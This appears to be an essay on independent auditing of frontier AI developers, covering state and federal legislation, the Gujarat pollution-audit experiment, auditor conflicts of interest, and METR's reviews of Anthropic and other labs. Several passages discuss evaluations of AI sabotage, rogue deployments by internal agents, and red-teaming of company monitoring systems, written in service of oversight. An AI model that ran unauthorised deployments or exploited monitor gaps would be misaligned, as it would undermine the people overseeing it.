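Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must be audited annually. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first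 violation and $3 million for later ones.

MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, which describes the bill before it became law, says auditors must assess whether the company complies with its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The requirement to assess controls is promising because it should lead auditors to the operating records. The company would publish a summary, and regulators would get a redacted version.

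In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte began with a more ambitious draft in June 2026. It would have required every large developer to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These bodies would continually assess whether a developer's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The draft called for audits twice a year and gave the verifiers some protection from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

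In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, a licensed verifier would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the developer followed it. This would help with weak frameworks, because a company could no longer pass simply by promising little. But the licensed verifiers would examine only "very large" developers, a group that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts at roughly five companies. Developers in the next tier, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need only the annual audit.

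OpenAI endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, the government could block dangerous models, and stronger state laws would survive. This seems to give officials a bigger role than the July version did, under which the Commerce Department would mainly have set the licensing criteria and stepped in only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress has not passed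 any version.

The White House has relied on promises instead. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

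The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took its place.) They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for independent board members to meet by then to review compliance. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". A company could arguably meet that description by paying someone to test one model for three weeks, which would be AAL-1 at best.

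Two weeks before the accord, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

### Can auditors do the job?

Four weeks is a short time to find a good auditor, and there may not be enough of them. Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts as small, and many of those experts own shares in the companies they would examine. The proposed solution is to bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Accounting firms, security testers and AI specialists could form joint teams, and academics, including graduate students, could train for the work. This will take time, so the 2028 date in Illinois looks more realistic than the accord's deadline.

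Money is less of an obstacle, at least for developers. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers about 0.2% of its annual revenue. Legal risk may matter more. A developer's lawsuit over a critical report could ruin a small auditor, so small auditors might refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but warn against making it so broad that neither the auditor nor the developer is liable when something goes wrong.

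The danger of leaks is a reason to limit what auditors can see or take away. Companies preparing to merge do this by letting selected people study confidential files in "clean rooms", separate from anyone who could exploit what they learn. An AI auditor could likewise work at the developer's offices or on a device the developer controls, and different auditors could see different parts of the business. Researchers have also tested a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that lets an evaluator and a developer work together without revealing their secrets to each other, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use. Safeguards for the deepest access are therefore still partly at the research stage. Checking whether staff responded to alerts is easier, because it takes logs and interviews but no copy of the model's weights.

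Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors also lack detailed, generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. An early standard called AEF-1 covers matters such as the evaluator's independence and access, but it gives more guidance on how to conduct an assessment than on what level of safety is good enough. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, withdraw credentials from bad auditors and perhaps have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The field could try repeat audits without waiting for Congress. If two competent teams looked at the same evidence and reached different conclusions, customers would learn not to put much weight on either.

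Detailed standards could also make companies more likely to concentrate on satisfying a fixed list of checks rather than on overseeing their AI well. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews would have passed many such checks. Financial auditing has long-established standards, yet auditors still failed badly at Enron and at the German payments company Wirecard.

Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed but let auditors choose their methods and widen the inquiry when something looks odd. They point to penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own computer systems. These testers look for weaknesses that nobody thought to list, and often stay on good terms with the client while the two sides fix the problems. An auditor of human review could similarly measure how long reviewers spend on each case, as Cigna did in a spreadsheet. That requires records made during the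 review, and Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without them. It also requires an auditor willing to ask for a spreadsheet that the client would rather withhold, which may depend on who chose and pays the auditor.

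## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

In most industries the company under audit chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. The auditor therefore has a reason not to ask for records that might reveal problems. The effect of this conflict of interest is hard to measure, because someone has to establish the facts independently and compare them with the auditor's report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this for pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

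### The audits Gujarat already had

Since 1996 Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant in the study hired a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and report to the plant and the state regulator. A plant that submitted no report could lose its water and electricity.

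Plants chose and paid their own auditors, but the rules against cheating looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. People in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

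### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck, but the visits were unannounced. The colleges held a different class of licence and could never audit these plants, so they had no future business there to protect.

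In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how much those readings varied. This put different pollutants on a common scale, so the researchers could average the results into one score for each auditor. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000 rupees, so rewarding accuracy did not increase the total paid.

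Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this could happen.

### What the backchecks found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, and that 73% of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backchecks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If the auditors' readings had bunched just below the limit because plants cleaned up only as much as they had to, the backchecks would have bunched there too. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

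The new system cut these false passes by 80%, but auditors still put 39% of the particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, so the researchers could check whether the new system looked better only because its terms attracted more honest firms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. Its skills and equipment were the same at both kinds of plant, so its incentives are the most likely explanation. Extra income that gave firms the means to do better work is a less likely one, because it would have improved their audits under both systems. A stricter comparison, using only readings with a matching backcheck, found a difference in the same direction, but it covered far fewer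 readings and its result could be due to chance.

This result is encouraging for AI, where experts are scarce. If incentives explain much of an auditor's leniency, better ways of choosing and paying auditors could improve the work of existing ones.

The plants changed their behaviour too. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the drop was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, although they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

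Honest audits probably had this effect because the regulator punished plants that far exceeded the limits. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. An AI developer that has signed a voluntary accord has much less to fear from a truthful report, so better audits might inform the public without changing what the developer does.

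### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, flat fees and backchecks together and added accuracy pay at the same plants a year later, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They had too few plants to test each change alone, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without backchecks, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants kept choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business, even with backchecks. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the work would still have to skip some of it.

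There is limited evidence on the effects of the separate parts. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Nothing else obvious changed then, but the researchers had not randomized the timing. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate soon after a backcheck at one of their plants, presumably because they realized someone might be watching.

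Higher pay may not be enough. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's 2003 study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

People often propose compulsory rotation, which makes companies change auditors every few years. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for it before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but it did not become law. Gujarat's old system had a form of rotation, its three-year cap, and auditors still gave false passes to 29% of readings. Every plant had the cap, so we can't tell whether or how much it helped, but it wasn't enough while plants could choose their next auditor.

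Credit ratings offer a comparison from a richer and more closely watched industry. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The agencies may also have used different methods, but that alone would not explain why the gap was wider in those cases.

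Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, the bundled debts that played a large part in the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. It therefore seems to matter which part of an organization an evaluator works for, as well as who pays the organization.

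None of this establishes how large the effect would be in AI. The plants in Gujarat were small, audit prices were below cost, and everyone involved already thought the reports were poor. AI evaluators work under more public scrutiny and have reputations to protect. But a Gujarati audit firm had hundreds of possible clients, while an AI auditor may have only five or six important ones, so it risks more by offending any one of them.

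### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether the models pursue aims Anthropic did not intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

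Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a shared pool or from government. It is not waiting for those sources because neither exists yet. So the company being evaluated has chosen its evaluator and is paying it. The Gujarat experiment removed both of these features from the old system. Anthropic's frankness about the problem is welcome, but it does not remove the incentive this arrangement creates.

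Accenture also has more at stake than its fee. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore sells services built around the product it will evaluate, and could lose customers of its own if its report is damning.

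A month after the deal, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's criteria for independence. An evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole could easily survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may meet the financial test, but the joint business group depends on Anthropic far more. Given what Griffin and Tang found inside the rating agency, Accenture should make sure nobody who sells Claude-based services has a say in the evaluators' pay or promotion.

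The main argument for the deal is its scale. If Anthropic spreads its $1 billion evenly, it will spend $200 million a year. When seeking donations, METR (2025) wrote that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. If evaluators refuse all company money, far less evaluation may take place. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they would in more established industries. The Gujarat results partly support this, because an audit fee has to cover the cost of an honest audit. But the Gujarat auditors' better pay came from a pool that the plants did not control.

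### METR's funding and social ties

By contrast, METR, which began working inside Anthropic in October 2026, has never accepted funding from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of the leading ones. Most of its income comes from donations by foundations and individuals, and a small part comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It does use large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers sell access to their models.

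Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, first citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks METR would fail a similar test.

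Gyges thinks METR's funding is less separate from AI companies than it looks. The free tokens METR receives may be worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that money came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

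Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

METR's published work is the best answer to the charge that METR is too close to the companies. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

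METR has challenged Anthropic too. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version of the report, it said that a factor above two was plausible. METR had access to that version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states publicly that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to volunteer.

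Auditors who criticize their clients can still be lenient. Gujarat's old auditors reported about 17% of readings as over the limit but hid many more violations. METR's reports show that it is willing to embarrass a developer, but readers cannot know whether it would have been harsher without the friendships. Only a second team with the same access and different ties could test that.

The Gujarat evidence also bears on some of Gyges's objections more than others. It concerns fees and the choice of auditor, and METR takes no fees. It reveals little about the effect of friendships, except that firms with the same people and habits reported differently once their incentives changed. But Anthropic chose METR, as audited companies chose their auditors under the old Gujarat system, and it controls METR's access. Brundage and colleagues note that an evaluator who needs access to a developer's future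 models may hesitate to publish something that puts that access at risk. This applies to an unpaid evaluator as much as to a paid one. Gyges's point about authority is also sound, since only a law or a binding contract could stop Anthropic from dismissing an unwelcome evaluator.

Relying on donors has its own problems, because many people who care enough about AI safety to fund it also work at AI companies or own shares in them. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The policy describes the money as donations without conditions. Transluce had taken no money directly from developers and had carried out no paid evaluations, but a fall in Anthropic's share price could still reduce its income.

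Transluce's policy follows AEF-1, an early standard for outside evaluations that requires evaluators to publish their conflict-of-interest rules. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. It is lenient about ties through family and friends, doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies, and cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. Several organizations that would have to follow the standard, including METR and Transluce, founded the forum that wrote it.

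Some of these gaps are easy to close. Brundage and colleagues would require waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. Disclosing an evaluator's reasons to be lenient also helps readers decide how much to trust its report. But disclosure doesn't remove those reasons, so Brundage and colleagues also call for an urgent search for other ways to pay evaluators.

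### Other ways to pay for audits

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives without recommending one, because they think there is too little evidence to choose. A regulator could run a fund that pays the auditors, the option closest to the Gujarat experiment. An industry body or independent organization could instead collect a levy from every developer. Even a small levy could pay for many more audits than take place now. At 0.2% of revenue, for example, a developer earning $10 billion a year would contribute $20 million, enough for several of the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

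A levy on developers can pay for audits without tying an auditor's fee to its findings, but only if the developers do not control the fund. If an industry body collected the levy and picked the auditors, the developers could still collectively favour lenient ones. An independent board or a regulator would need to choose the auditors.

Taxpayers could also pay the auditor, which would then not need to please any developer. But it might need to please the government, which could cut its budget or want a favoured national company to look safe. A levy fixed in law would be harder to cut in a bad year than a grant.

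Brundage and colleagues think insurers are natural employers of auditors, because a company that must pay for the damage when an AI system fails wants an accurate estimate of the risk and loses money if its auditor is too lenient. But an insurer cares about losses it would have to cover, so it has little reason to investigate a catastrophe far larger than the policy's limit, or harm for which nobody could successfully claim. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer with such an exclusion would have no reason to pay for an audit.

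Large customers in fields such as health care or finance could also share the cost. A hospital that uses AI to help make decisions wants to know whether the product works and whether the promised human review takes place. It cares less about how a developer monitors agents inside the developer's own network, so this money would probably go to audits of products and deployers. Brundage and colleagues also mention combining funding sources. Customers and insurers could sensibly pay for product audits, while a levy pays for audits of developers' internal risks.

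### Which Gujarat reforms could work for AI

| Reform in Gujarat | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | A regulator draws the auditor from a list of qualified teams without serious conflicts | Few teams qualify, and many have ties to the large developers |
| A flat fee from a central pool | A levy pays a fixed price for each level of audit | Costs differ between companies, and someone independent must run the pool |
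| Unannounced backchecks of 20% of readings | A second team repeats a random part of the audit | The developer holds the records, and its systems change quickly |
| Pay tied to accuracy | The first team earns more when its figures match the second team's | This works for counts and test scores, but not for judgements |

The flat fee is the easiest to copy. Regulators could also watch for very low prices, which were a sign of poor auditing in Gujarat. If a developer paid $50,000 for a basic audit, a sixth of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate, regulators would have reason to question how thorough it was.

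Random assignment is harder because there are few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organizations, including government institutes, employed a few hundred people to evaluate the most capable AI. Choosing at random between two or three acceptable teams would still help, because a developer could no longer reward a lenient team by hiring it again.

Backcheckers need something definite to measure. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's monitor covered 98% of its AI agents' activity in a given week, and that staff followed the procedure for 190 of 200 alerts. The backcheckers would estimate the coverage themselves from records of computing use, without relying on the developer's list of monitored systems. They would also trace what staff did about a random sample of the alerts. If they found 80% coverage, or alerts that staff had closed without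 reading, the auditor would have to explain the difference. They could check a deployer's claim of human review by measuring again how long reviewers spent on each case and whether they opened the file. They could check a safety test by rerunning it on the same version of the model.

The developer would have to preserve the records and the model version as the first auditor saw them, because an honest auditor could otherwise look inaccurate.

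Even then, a backcheck on a developer's own records would mainly catch a careless or lenient auditor. If the developer had altered the logs, the auditor and the backcheckers could reach the same wrong answer. The engineering colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem because they measured the smoke and water themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) that could help. The person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could arrange with a few people at a developer to run a harmless agent outside the monitoring system, then see whether the auditor noticed the gap.

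The backcheckers, like the colleges, should also have no prospect of winning the developer's business. University teams and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, could do some of the work. Anthropic already works with several evaluators and could ask one to repeat a random fifth of another's checks, but if Anthropic chose both teams, each would still have reason to please it. Illinois will have a better opportunity when its audits become compulsory in 2028, because the state could choose the second team itself. Repeating a fifth of a $1 million audit might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, including the time the new team needs to learn the developer's systems.

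## What evaluators inside AI companies may see and publish

Even an auditor with no reason to please the company can't tell the public much if the company withholds important records or cuts them from the report. Most outside testers of AI models see little. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some had only days to study a new model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. A few evaluators have negotiated far better terms. METR has negotiated the most, and its agreements since 2025 show what companies have been willing to concede.

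### Reviewing the company's own argument

In October 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning that a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. METR read the unredacted report and some existing internal documents, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees. Anthropic told METR, for example, how much the computing power behind its models had grown with each new model. Anthropic's argument relied on the new models being similar to older ones, which the public had no other way to check.

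METR agreed that the risk was very low. It had no legal powers, but by asking several people about the same thing, it helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about whether certain training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not stand up to a developer trying to game the review. METR was also critiquing Anthropic's case rather than building its own, so Anthropic set the terms of the discussion. Anthropic decided what to remove from the public version of its report, and METR could only comment on whether those choices were reasonable.

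METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published a review of each version and an appendix explaining how the two reviews differed. Readers could therefore see what METR had thought before Anthropic made changes.

### A review that disagreed

METR has publicly criticized Anthropic despite working closely with it. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). In May, METR published its view that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

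Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and it had found in earlier research that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had overlooked a middle case, in which AI greatly speeds up research long before it can do all of it.

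METR still agreed, for different reasons, that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough to pose a greater risk, as did the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Although Anthropic's conclusion was right, the same method could easily lead to a wrong conclusion about a more capable model.

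METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote a second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, to take account of the planned changes. For this review, METR had an internal Anthropic review of the report, some results from the company's monitoring for signs of faster research, and the full list of survey questions. METR still recommended that readers refer to its original review, which judged the report as Anthropic first supplied it.

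Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, did discuss the middle case. It gave a rough figure for how much AI was speeding up the company's research, the "not yet by a factor of 2" that METR later criticized. According to Brinsa, the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and added that this was more likely too high than too low. So Anthropic had some basis for its public wording.

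In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had reached one of its own early-warning thresholds. METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. It published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. An early warning loses much of its value in that time if AI research is moving twice as fast as before.

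### Four companies and a silent exit

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to detect and stop.

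METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which no company could veto. This was an improvement, because companies had previously required METR to get their approval for certain evaluation reports. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

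METR openly acknowledged that the companies had other ways to influence the result. For example, any company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and dropped out. A company with something alarming to hide would have the strongest reason to leave, so the companies in such a report may look better than the industry as a whole.

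A company could also remove or anonymize any private information about itself. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. METR said it depended on good relationships with the companies, and that this had affected its judgement about which removals to contest.

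METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Cutting weak claims is normal, but readers cannot check whether METR demanded better evidence for criticism than for praise. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That probably made it easier to get all four to take part, but customers would have learned little about which one monitored its agents best.

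METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. Besides testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, METR has tested parts of Anthropic's and found new vulnerabilities in them.

### The terms for evaluators who work inside

By September 2026 both companies were promising evaluators more freedom to publish. Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 13 October 2026) reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

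Anthropic announced its terms two days later in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees would get nearly the same access as Anthropic's staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of abilities such as deception, evading oversight and hacking. In mid-November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

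| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can remove | How else it can limit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, some internal documents, written answers and interviews | Passages of its own report | It chooses which documents to share |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Internal models and private information from four companies | Any private information about itself | It can leave silently before approving disclosure |
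| METR staff inside Anthropic, October 2026 | Almost everything an ordinary employee can see | Information covered by "narrow" redactions | It can end the arrangement |
| OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 | What falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Confidential information | It can ask for a delay, and its consent is needed for the scope |

The scope of an assessment may matter more than the right to redact. If an assessor at OpenAI had agreed to study only how staff used AI agents, its published report could have been complete and accurate without mentioning the Hugging Face break-in. Assessors should therefore publish their scope, including anything the company refused to let them examine.

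A company's request to delay publication is weaker than a veto, but an assessor who hopes to examine the company's next model may find the request hard to refuse. A delay of a few weeks can be sensible while engineers fix a security hole. But if the delay has no fixed limit, the company could hold back a finding about a model until it has replaced the model and the finding no longer matters.

### What Anthropic removed in November

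METR began its most detailed study of Anthropic before the company announced these terms. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

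The access was better than METR had expected, according to Brinsa, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to use the unreleased models itself. In the spring, by contrast, all four companies had let it use their internal models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

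Readers could see only part of the evidence behind METR's findings. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing. It did so at the top of the report, saying that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but for this study it could remove any non-public information, which is much broader than what it had announced in October.

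The timing made the redactions more awkward. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in a sale that could have been the largest ever. In September Amodei had also urged the industry to slow down. Investors and policymakers both had reasons to want the missing evidence. There is no sign that the share sale influenced what Anthropic removed, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

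METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said the table and notes elsewhere in the report covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some of the descriptions had to be vague because clearer ones would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. The table is still clearly better than the spring report's approach, which allowed supporting details to be removed without readers knowing. Readers can now see which kinds of evidence are missing and trust the related conclusions less.

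The remaining public evidence supports a rough version of METR's main estimate. It comes mostly from an index that combines scores on many tests into one measure of a model's ability. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. A sceptical reader could therefore accept that progress has sped up but doubt that it has doubled.

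Readers have much less evidence on whether the acceleration will continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR as having seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take this conclusion on trust.

People also tend to assume that redacted evidence supports what they already believe. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain what to make of it. Readers therefore can't infer from the redactions that the hidden evidence was more alarming.

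### Are the companies' reasons good?

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is partly about safety. If a report explained how the company had doubled its pace, rivals could copy the method, and the industry would speed up just as Amodei was asking it to slow down. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Both motives may be genuine, and outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular redaction.

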